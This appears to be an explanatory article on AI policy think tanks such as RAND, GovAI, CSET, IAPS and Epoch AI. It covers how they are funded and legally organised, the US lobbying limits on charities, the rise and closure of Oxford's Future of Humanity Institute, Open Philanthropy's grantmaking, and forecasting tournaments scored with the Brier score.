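# AI policy think tanks that also do research and forecasting: how they are organised, funded and staffed

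## What a think tank is, who pays for one, and what a forecast adds

AI policy think tanks are organisations outside government that research public policy on artificial intelligence to inform or influence it. Since about 2016, a group has emerged that combines this research with forecasts of AI's progress and direct advice to governments. It includes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the research group Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI may develop. RAND, a much older and larger American research organisation, has added AI to its work on technology policy. All of them are nonprofits or parts of one and have little to sell to the public, so they depend on grantmakers,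 donors and government agencies. Each kind of funder influences the work in a different way.

### Three models

Political scientists have never agreed on a definition of the think tank, as James McGann found when he reviewed their attempts in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016). Much of the disagreement is about independence. Requiring a think tank to be free of government money would exclude RAND, and requiring it to be free of political parties would exclude Germany's party foundations. McGann treated autonomy as a matter of degree and focused on whether an organisation produces research and advice that help officials and the public make decisions.

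Kent Weaver's widely used classification, from *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989), divides think tanks into universities without students, contract researchers and advocacy tanks. The usual example of a university without students is the Brookings Institution in Washington. Foundations, companies and individual donors fund it. Its researchers have strong academic credentials, choose many of their own topics, and write books and journal articles. The model's weakness is that scholars like to be complete and to qualify what they say, while officials want something short and definite.

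RAND is the standard example of a contract researcher. It began in 1946 as a project backed by the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. It also runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that carry out studies for the government. It lists the Department of Homeland Security as the sponsor of one and the Department of War as the sponsor of the other three. A contract researcher usually knows that someone wants its findings, but the client may want a particular answer.

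The Heritage Foundation is an advocacy think tank on the American right. In such organisations, leaders set the agenda, and staff tend to come from government, political parties and interest groups. They typically publish short papers that each argue for one policy while the debate is still going on. This makes the work easy for busy legislators to use, but opponents can also easily ignore it.

Weaver warned that mixing the models can be difficult, but the AI institutes do mix them. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), for example, describes academic-style papers, requests from AI companies and governments for expert input, and a training programme for people who want to enter the field.

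### Where the money comes from

An endowment is a stock of invested money whose returns pay for work year after year. It leaves outsiders the least influence because the think tank doesn't have to keep asking for the money, although the original donor may have attached conditions. Few think tanks have a large one. Brookings has historically drawn about 20 percent of its revenue from its endowment, its largest single source. RAND is more typical. It drew $10.7 million in fiscal year 2025 from funds that its board had set aside, equal to about 2 percent of its expenses, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. RAND says it spends its endowment income and philanthropic gifts on questions too new or too urgent for its usual clients.

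A general support grant is money that an organisation may spend on anything within its mission. The funder picks the organisation and can decline to renew, but does not pick the reports. The grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving came close to this in May 2025, when it gave RAND $2.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records that he divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. The gift was about half of one percent of RAND's annual revenue. The same amount could be the whole budget of a ten-person institute, whose staff would find it hard not to think about losing it, even if the grant letter let them spend it as they chose.

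A project grant pays for one stated piece of work, so the funder helps to choose the question. The funder need not have any say over the answer, but a donor who pays for enough questions of one kind can shape what an institute knows about. The Brookings chapter reported in 2016 that much think tank funding had become project money, and warned that a wealthy partisan donor could determine the research agenda. At RAND, for example, $71.9 million of the $96.7 million in contributions in fiscal year 2025 came with restrictions on purpose or timing. The restricted share may be higher, because RAND counts a gift as unrestricted if it meets the donor's conditions within the year.

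Government contracts give the payer the most control. The agency usually writes the question and may also decide who can read the result. In 1995 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid an American and a South African think tank to assess its programmes in South Africa. One of their conclusions was that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress. USAID refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed. One case from thirty years ago doesn't show how often this happens, and suppressed studies are hard to count.

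RAND relies heavily on such contracts. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, and the federal agencies it lists supplied about $334 million of that, or 71 percent. Contributions and foundations supplied another $91 million. The audited accounts put the federal share at 92 percent, but only of US contracts and grants, a total that excludes donations.

Companies that give to a think tank often have a commercial interest in the rules the think tank studies. A company seldom needs to ask for anything in return, because both sides know it can stop giving. It may also stop for reasons unrelated to the research. For example, the General Motors Foundation cut its regular contributions to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, after the 2008 financial crisis.

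The number of funders matters too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, once got more than half its budget from Koch family foundations, and its founder later fought the Koch brothers for control of it. McGann calls an organisation "quasi-independent" if one donor, interest group or agency provides most of its money and also has significant influence over its operations. Several of the AI institutes have relied heavily on a single grantmaker, but it is unclear whether the label fits them, because published accounts do not establish whether the grantmaker has that influence.

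### Borrowing a charity's legal status

A new institute usually needs tax-exempt status, a payroll and proper accounts before a foundation will fund it. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity supplies these, usually for a fee. The sponsor receives the institute's grants, employs its staff, pays its bills and answers to the tax authorities, while the institute's leaders run the work.

Part of the price of sponsorship is a fee, which Business Law Today says is commonly 5 to 15 percent of the funds raised. Rethink Priorities, a research charity that has sponsored several AI organisations, says in *Special Projects* that its fees typically start at 14 percent, or $140,000 on a budget of $1 million. In return, it runs hiring rounds and handles visa applications, tax compliance and event planning. By the end of 2025 the programme had received 195 expressions of interest and supported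 15 projects, including Epoch AI, whose director, Jaime Sevilla, said the arrangement had freed hundreds of hours of work.

A sponsored project also gives up some control. In a common form of sponsorship, the project is legally an internal programme of the sponsor, so the funds belong to the sponsor and its board has the final say on how to spend them. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) advises projects to check a sponsor's approach before signing, because some sponsors keep significant oversight of activities and others leave projects largely alone. The difference matters if a founder later wants to leave or publishes something that embarrasses the sponsor.

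### How much a charity may lobby

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much they can lobby. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, for example by contacting legislators to support or oppose a bill or by urging the public to do so. Actions by executive agencies do not count as legislation, which matters for AI policy because agencies make many of the important decisions. IAPS, for instance, publishes proposals on US export controls for advanced chips, according to its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. Under the tax definition, a charity is lobbying if it asks senators to vote for a bill that tightens those controls, but not if it presses the Commerce Department to make the same change by regulation.

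A charity may publish nonpartisan analysis without becoming what the regulations call an "action" organisation, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher. The IRS has also allowed charities to give technical advice on legislation when a congressional committee asks for it.

By default, lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. No percentage defines "substantial". The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers put in, and a charity that goes too far in a single year can lose its tax exemption. Many advisers dislike a rule this vague, and a charity can opt out of it by filing a one-page form. It then comes under the expenditure test, which counts only money. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale:

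- 20 percent of the first $500,000 of spending on the charity's exempt purposes
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, until the allowance reaches $1 million

An institute that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. According to Political Law Briefing (2026), no more than a quarter of that allowance, or $62,500, may go on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public. If the institute spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500, and it could lose its tax exemption if it repeatedly exceeded the limit over four years. Because the allowance is capped at $1 million, big organisations may spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying than small ones. For a charity with RAND's expenses, the cap is about 0.2 percent of spending.

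Private foundations follow separate rules, which depend on the type of grant. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies if it does not earmark the money for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying (IRS, *General support grants to public charities*). A grant for a specific project cannot exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying, so if a project costs $500,000 and $60,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give at most $440,000 (IRS, *Specific project grants*). Groups that want to lobby without limit can organise under section 501(c)(4) instead (Congressional Research Service, 2010), but their donors generally cannot deduct the gifts from tax.

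### From a worry to a question with a score

Much writing on AI policy consists of warnings, such as "advanced models may soon be too numerous for regulators to supervise". No outcome could prove this warning wrong, because "advanced", "soon" and "too numerous" have no fixed meaning. A forecaster has to define each term. "Advanced" might mean trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that the European Union's AI Act also uses. "Too numerous" might mean more than 200 such models, and "soon" might mean by the end of 2028. The forecaster also has to name in advance who will count the models.

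The worry then becomes a question of whether a named public database will list more than 200 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 31 December 2028. One person may say 35 percent and another 80. On that date the count gives the answer, and anyone can score both forecasts, for example by the squared difference between probability and outcome (the Brier score). A single question shows little about either forecaster, since events with a 35 percent chance often happen. But with scores from many questions, an official can see whose forecasts deserve attention.

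GovAI researchers have made similar forecasts, estimating how many models will pass various computing thresholds through 2028, to inform regulation that relies on those thresholds. A regulator could use such estimates to decide where to set a threshold and how many staff to hire. But a count of large models doesn't measure how dangerous they are, and a smaller model may do more harm than any of the 200.

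Rare disasters are harder to forecast. In a December 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti turned the general fear that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons into a conditional estimate. He considered a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, with AI also enabling them to plan workable attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (forecasters with unusually accurate records) reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, all with wide uncertainty.

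A reader can now argue with each step, which is an improvement on a bare warning. But the final probability is almost impossible to check. If the risk is 0.15 percent a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5 percent; if it is 1.0 percent a year, the chance is still about 90 percent. Ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Forecasters therefore look for early signs that can be checked sooner. Another GovAI project asked experts when AI models would reach particular biological capabilities, and the models had already crossed thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030. Because the experts had given dates, readers could see that their forecasts were too late.

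### The institutes and their largest private funder

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of its members began working on the risks of advanced AI when few others did, and many early funders and staff of these think tanks came from the movement.

Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It used the name Open Philanthropy until it announced the change in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the aim of effective altruism remains "pretty core" to its work, though the label now has "a lot of baggage" (Ben Smith, *Coefficient Giving's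 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

The table also includes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks in Washington.

| Institute | Founded | Legal form | Main funders | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1948 (as a project, 1946) | Independent US nonprofit | US federal agencies; also foundations and donors, including Coefficient Giving | Research, forecasting, advice, training |
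| GovAI | About 2016 | Nonprofit; formerly part of the University of Oxford | Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers | Research, forecasting, advice, training |
| CSET | 2019 | Centre within Georgetown University | Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers | Research, advice, some forecasting |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | US nonprofit; formerly sponsored by Rethink Priorities | Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers | Research, forecasting |
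| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | US nonprofit | Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers | Training |
| IAPS | 2023 | Nonprofit think tank; began within Rethink Priorities | Private grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving | Research, advice, training |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | US nonprofit | Private donors and grantmakers | Forecasting, research, advice |

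## 2005 to 2021: university institutes and the first large grants

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2005 with enough money for three years. Its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, wanted to study threats to human survival and technologies that did not exist yet. Academic funders seldom pay for subjects with no track record and no home discipline, so he needed a donor. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Only £1.3 million of this went to Bostrom between 2006 and 2012, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, written by one of its first researchers.

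### What Oxford supplied

In its early years FHI had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Oxford gave the group an affiliation that officials recognised, a payroll and access to students. Universities also hold the licences that British employers need to sponsor work visas. From 2018 FHI paid for doctoral scholarships, which drew students from law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology, and it ran a two-year programme for young researchers. At least eight of its staff presented work to the UK parliament, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015. He had also written a bestseller by then, so it is hard to say how many of these invitations were due to the Oxford name.

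Most of the early money was for research on a specified subject. The European Union paid for a study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the reinsurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on the risk models that insurers share. Between 2005 and 2016 about 60 percent of FHI's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. One member complained at the time that seeking academic grants forced the group into less relevant work, and worried that donors would then hold that work against the group.

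AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on risks to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Larger grants followed, the biggest from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff and could now mostly choose its own research questions.

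Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, with help from Oxford. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. The two institutes studied the same core subject and often worked together. For example, the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin led the Oxford workshop that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might unfold.

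Policy work needed different skills from philosophy or computer science. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had led a research group at Yale, joined FHI to start its Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. GovAI treats the programme and the Yale group as its predecessors and gives 2018 as its founding year, although its latest annual report counts from about 2016.

### What Oxford cost

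FHI had to hire within Oxford's pay scales and rules. The rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty, although the institute was meant to combine disciplines. They also favoured people from conventional academic careers, and Sandberg says this sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. Because dismissing anyone was also nearly impossible, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them.

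Administration was slow even for approved grants. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it, an amount of work they named "the Oxford". In 2020 FHI researchers built a COVID-19 forecasting site that reached 10,000 users a day, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for its expansion. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the site was never expanded. Much of the £13.3 million also went unspent, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped new hires altogether.

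The faculty also had complaints. By Ough's account, FHI staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's email and left the faculty paying for a visitor's SIM card. These were small things, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

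FHI had also outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, but FHI was more interested in ideas that might change what people outside the university did. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI, which suggests that the rules alone did not cause FHI to close.

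### GovAI leaves and FHI closes

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administrators. GovAI's own announcement said more specifically that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and that the university would not let him hold both jobs. These accounts may both be true, since a more flexible employer might have allowed the dual appointment, though Oxford had a fair reason to worry about a research director on an AI company's payroll. GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit that October, kept its research programme, and said its new flexibility would let it do more to train and connect people in the field.

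FHI stayed at Oxford but shrank after the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining an Oxford college or leaving the university, but they valued the Oxford affiliation and none of the plans succeeded. In January 2023 Bostrom published and repudiated a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

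The university has said little about its reasons. Its statement to Ough began, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and acknowledged the institute's contribution but did not explain the decision. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds, so this account probably underrepresents the faculty's side.

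Work on AI governance continued at Oxford under other management. The Oxford Martin School, which also grew out of James Martin's gift, has an AI Governance Initiative where Dafoe is a visiting scholar, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The closure ended an arrangement in which a fast-growing institute with its own donors depended on a small humanities faculty to approve its hires and process its grants.

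### Papers or people

A year before GovAI left, its director set out a theory of what such a group is for. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that research helps if it improves the decisions that will eventually matter. AI researchers, company heads, generals, diplomats or heads of state may make those decisions, and research could help them by supplying a technical solution, a shared understanding of a risk, or an adviser they trust.

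In what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. His example is vaccine research, because everyone knows in advance what a successful result would look like. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from the effects of research on the people who do it. They learn the subject, meet others who work on it and gain enough standing for officials to listen to them. Senior researchers also find out which juniors are good and help them into jobs. Dafoe guessed that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research came from these effects. For technical AI safety research, he attributed more of the value to the papers, but still less than half.

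His main reason was uncertainty about the questions. Advanced AI might arrive as a single system far more capable than people, as many specialised systems, or as a general technology like electricity that gradually changes economies and armies. Each possibility would call for different expertise. He thought a detailed plan for international control of AI, written many years ahead, was "almost guaranteed to fail", although the people who tried to write it would learn a great deal.

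He compared the problem to nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that no one could have known in 1913, such as Soviet espionage, the technical steps in making a bomb and the temperaments of a few negotiators. The most serious American plan relied on scientists like Robert Oppenheimer, who understood the physics and had access to the people in charge, and an earlier blueprint would have been of little use without such scientists.

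Dafoe thought that groups should still concentrate on producing good research, much as governments award science grants on merit while justifying the budget by the skills and businesses that result. He added that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution.

The early groups produced some evidence for each model. FHI and its collaborators wrote several papers that were useful in themselves:

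- From 2011 they surveyed AI researchers about when machines would match human abilities. The answers varied so much that Sandberg doubts they are accurate forecasts, but repeated surveys showed that experts' estimates were getting shorter.
- Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common misconceptions about its competition with the United States.
- In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Sandberg calls the proposal influential, but influence on a debate is a long way from a signed commitment.

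The best evidence for field-building is the later careers of the people involved. Ben Garfinkel, Helen Toner and Dario Amodei all co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of an FHI workshop. Garfinkel now directs GovAI, Toner heads CSET and Amodei runs Anthropic. Dafoe is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI. FHI's network also lasted after FHI closed, which would be hard to explain by its publications alone.

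However, this does not confirm the figure of 80 percent. Some of these people would have reached senior posts anyway, since the field grew very quickly and Amodei was already a leading AI researcher. A job title also doesn't show whether its holder makes better decisions than someone else would have. The theory is hard to refute, because writing even a paper that nobody reads may have trained its author. Believing it also suited the director of a growing institute, which is a reason to ask for evidence but not to reject the theory.

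Dafoe's reasoning implies that the balance should have shifted since 2020. GovAI takes requests from companies and governments, and now also publishes studies of narrow questions, such as whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Its researchers found that total costs were similar. A government deciding whether to allow such a project can use that finding without meeting the researchers.

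### A centre in Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was about three times FHI's largest. CSET belongs to Georgetown's school of foreign service, which trains diplomats and security officials and has many alumni in government. Advising officials was normal work there, unlike in the philosophy faculty that housed FHI. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* says Georgetown beat several other leading universities to host the center, partly because of its place in Washington's policy community.

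The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Many of the people he hired had similar backgrounds, as Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked for the Department of Homeland Security and for Matheny's old agency. Michael Sulmeyer had handled cyber policy at the Pentagon. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

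Such people know which questions an official will ask and how to answer them in two pages. They also have colleagues in government who will take their calls. The risk is that they bring their former agencies' assumptions with them. Open Philanthropy thought that security officials often wrongly assumed that having the best technology made a country safe. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident, or frighten a rival into striking first. Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET, whose staff these officials respected, could persuade them to take such dangers seriously.

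CSET's distinctive method is to build large datasets and have people who know the language and the subject interpret them. For a study published in September 2025, its researchers collected Chinese military procurement documents, picked out nearly 3,000 contract awards related to AI and looked at who had won them. The suppliers included newer commercial firms as well as traditional state-owned contractors, which showed how far the Chinese military draws on civilian industry. A second study examined what the military was trying to buy. CSET also publishes a map of scientific research and a tool that traces which countries make each part of the semiconductor supply chain. With its workforce researchers, it publishes another tool that shows where AI and cybersecurity workers train and where employers want them. It also ran a forecasting platform for some years.

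Datasets like these take years to build, and no single client would commission most of them. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said that CSET's funding let researchers follow the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. One early result, a paper on why advanced chips matter for AI, appeared about a year before chip shortages became front-page news. It was a product in Dafoe's sense, but an unusual one because most officials had not yet asked the question it answered.

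Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, both as general support, which brought its total to about $102 million. Matheny had left for a government post before the August grant. In 2019 the funder had said that his departure would force it to reconsider its support, and it evidently did so and decided that CSET could do without him. No other donor gave a comparable amount. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant to CSET of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2 percent of what Open Philanthropy had provided in an average year.

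By late 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. CSET said that former staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and that the White House and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had cited its research. The commission's citation is weaker evidence of influence, because Matheny was one of the commissioners. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), CSET says the study of Chinese contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. This is plausible, because the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at the conference where CSET discussed the study, but it is CSET's own account, and a study can inform oversight without changing the outcome.

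It is less clear whether CSET made US policymakers less committed to technological superiority. It has published work on AI accidents and on the automation of AI research. But much of its best-known work concerns competition with China, and it called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". An official could read the Chinese contract study as a reason to be cautious about military AI or as a reason to develop it faster.

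### Why the funder chose institutions over policies

Open Philanthropy knew it might be paying for the wrong advice. In 2020 it explained its approach in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which opens with a success from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The lead author, Ash Carter, presented the study to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to help their aides draft a law. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

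The story fits both of Dafoe's models. The foundations had paid for a written answer to an urgent question, and it became law quickly because its author knew the subject well enough to help write the bill that same day. Open Philanthropy used the example to show how much technology policy can achieve, and did not suggest that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI was urgent.

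In AI policy, Open Philanthropy could not name an equivalent law to aim for. It was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make such systems safer, or shift development to countries with lower standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes international politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare. Open Philanthropy did not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, a problem it called "sign uncertainty".

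The risk of harm matters to a grantmaker because it lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. A funder that accepts many failures in return for a few large successes can tolerate grants that achieve nothing, but grants that do harm offset the benefit of its successes.

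Open Philanthropy therefore had no fixed list of policy goals. It paid for research into which goals would help, for training and career advice, and for institutions that could advise governments as events unfolded. It made some exceptions where it was more confident, such as work on how to establish that an advanced AI system is reliable. It counted 37 grants it had made since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. They included five to FHI, some of them for Dafoe and GovAI, and one to Yale for Dafoe's earlier work.

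Funding experts postpones the choice of policy until more is known, which is an advantage when the technology is changing quickly. But experts who reach government will still have to choose between policies whose effects are unclear, and a funder that picks the experts has some influence over what they are likely to choose. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a version of this problem in its case for CSET, where it worried that drawing officials' attention to AI could bring regulation too early. It made the grant anyway because it believed that CSET shared its caution.

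## 2011 to 2023: forecasting tournaments and platforms enter policy research

Experience in government, which CSET looked for in its staff, shows little about how often a person's predictions come true. Intelligence agencies also had little evidence of how accurate their analysts' predictions were. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency that CSET's founding director Jason Matheny later ran, began a four-year contest to find out how to measure and improve judgement about world events. CSET and RAND went on to use the contest's methods in technology policy, and one of the winners co-founded an institute that applied them to the risks of AI.

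### The IARPA contest

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme funded five university-based teams, which answered about 100 questions a year. One question, from September 2011, was who would become president of Russia in 2012. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. They competed against each other and against a benchmark group, whose forecasts the organisers simply averaged. IARPA wanted the teams to improve on that average by more than 50 percent.

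The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the contest in all four years. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who made more than a million forecasts over that period. Tetlock's earlier research had given little reason to expect this success, because the political experts he studied often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance when forecasting events up to five years ahead.

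Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of these volunteers, who made over 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in the first two years. All had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83 percent were men. Although volunteers earned only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, many spent dozens of hours a week on the questions. The other four teams had trouble finding and keeping enough people.

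### How a forecast gets its score

The contest used the Brier score. For N yes-or-no questions, the formula is:

Brier score = ((p<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + (p<sub>2</sub> − o<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>N</sub> − o<sub>N</sub>)²) / N

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. IARPA's version added the squared error on the opposite outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 75 percent for an event that happened scored 0.125 under IARPA's rule, compared with 0.0625 under the formula above.

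Suppose two forecasters answer three questions, and the events in the first and third happen.

| | Question 1 (happened) | Question 2 (did not happen) | Question 3 (happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 40% | 60% | 0.11 |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.11 |
| Average of A and B | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.09 |

Forecaster A's squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, and Forecaster B's are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04. Both sets average 0.11. If the two forecasts are averaged before scoring, the error is 0.3 on every question and the score is 0.09, which is better than either forecaster's own score.

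This is partly because the score of an average forecast can never be worse than the mean of the individual scores, and it beats that mean by more when the forecasters disagree more. It can still be worse than the best forecaster's score. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share, which turned out to matter for AI.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70 percent, but 0.25 if they report 90 percent to look decisive.

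Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. An official can take their numbers at face value, but calibration alone isn't very useful. If three in ten of the possible coups on a watch list eventually take place, a forecaster who gives each a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the official tell which coups are more likely.

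### What training, teams and weighting added

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could measure the effects of some of its methods. Some volunteers took a short course in probability that taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that this training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over the control group in each of the four years. An institute could easily offer a similar course.

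Some of the other volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but saw what the crowd believed, and some joined online teams of about 15. Team members shared news articles and argued about the evidence. They did about 10 percent better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

At the end of a year the project moved the top 2 percent of its forecasters into separate teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and her colleagues found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, whereas success due to luck should have faded when new questions arrived. The best forecasters reasoned well about patterns, knew more about politics, were more open-minded and updated their forecasts more often.

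Finally, the project combined everyone's answers. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50 percent, so that an average of 70 percent might become 90. The project did this because each person knows only part of the evidence. If many people lean the same way for different reasons, together they have grounds for more confidence than any one of them has. In the worked example, moving the averages to 90, 10 and 90 percent would cut the score from 0.09 to 0.01. But a wrong answer at 90 percent scores 0.81, which is worse than the 0.49 for a wrong answer at 70 percent.

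With all these methods, the project beat the benchmark by about 70 percent, a bigger improvement than the other four teams achieved between them. The case study describes the gain from weighting as dramatic but gives no separate figure for it. Subtracting the effects of training and teamwork from the total would not give that figure, because those effects compare individuals under different conditions, while the 70 percent compares one combined forecast with another. Still, training and teamwork each brought gains of only around 10 percent, so much of the improvement probably came from choosing the forecasters and combining their answers.

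### Questions too distant to score

IARPA wanted to know how accurate a crowd could be, so it needed many questions with quick, clear answers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues in *Collaborative Intelligence* that this made the questions less relevant to policy. An official deciding in 2020 whether to restrict chip exports would have wanted to know how the restrictions would affect China's AI industry in 2030, but nobody can score that forecast until 2030.

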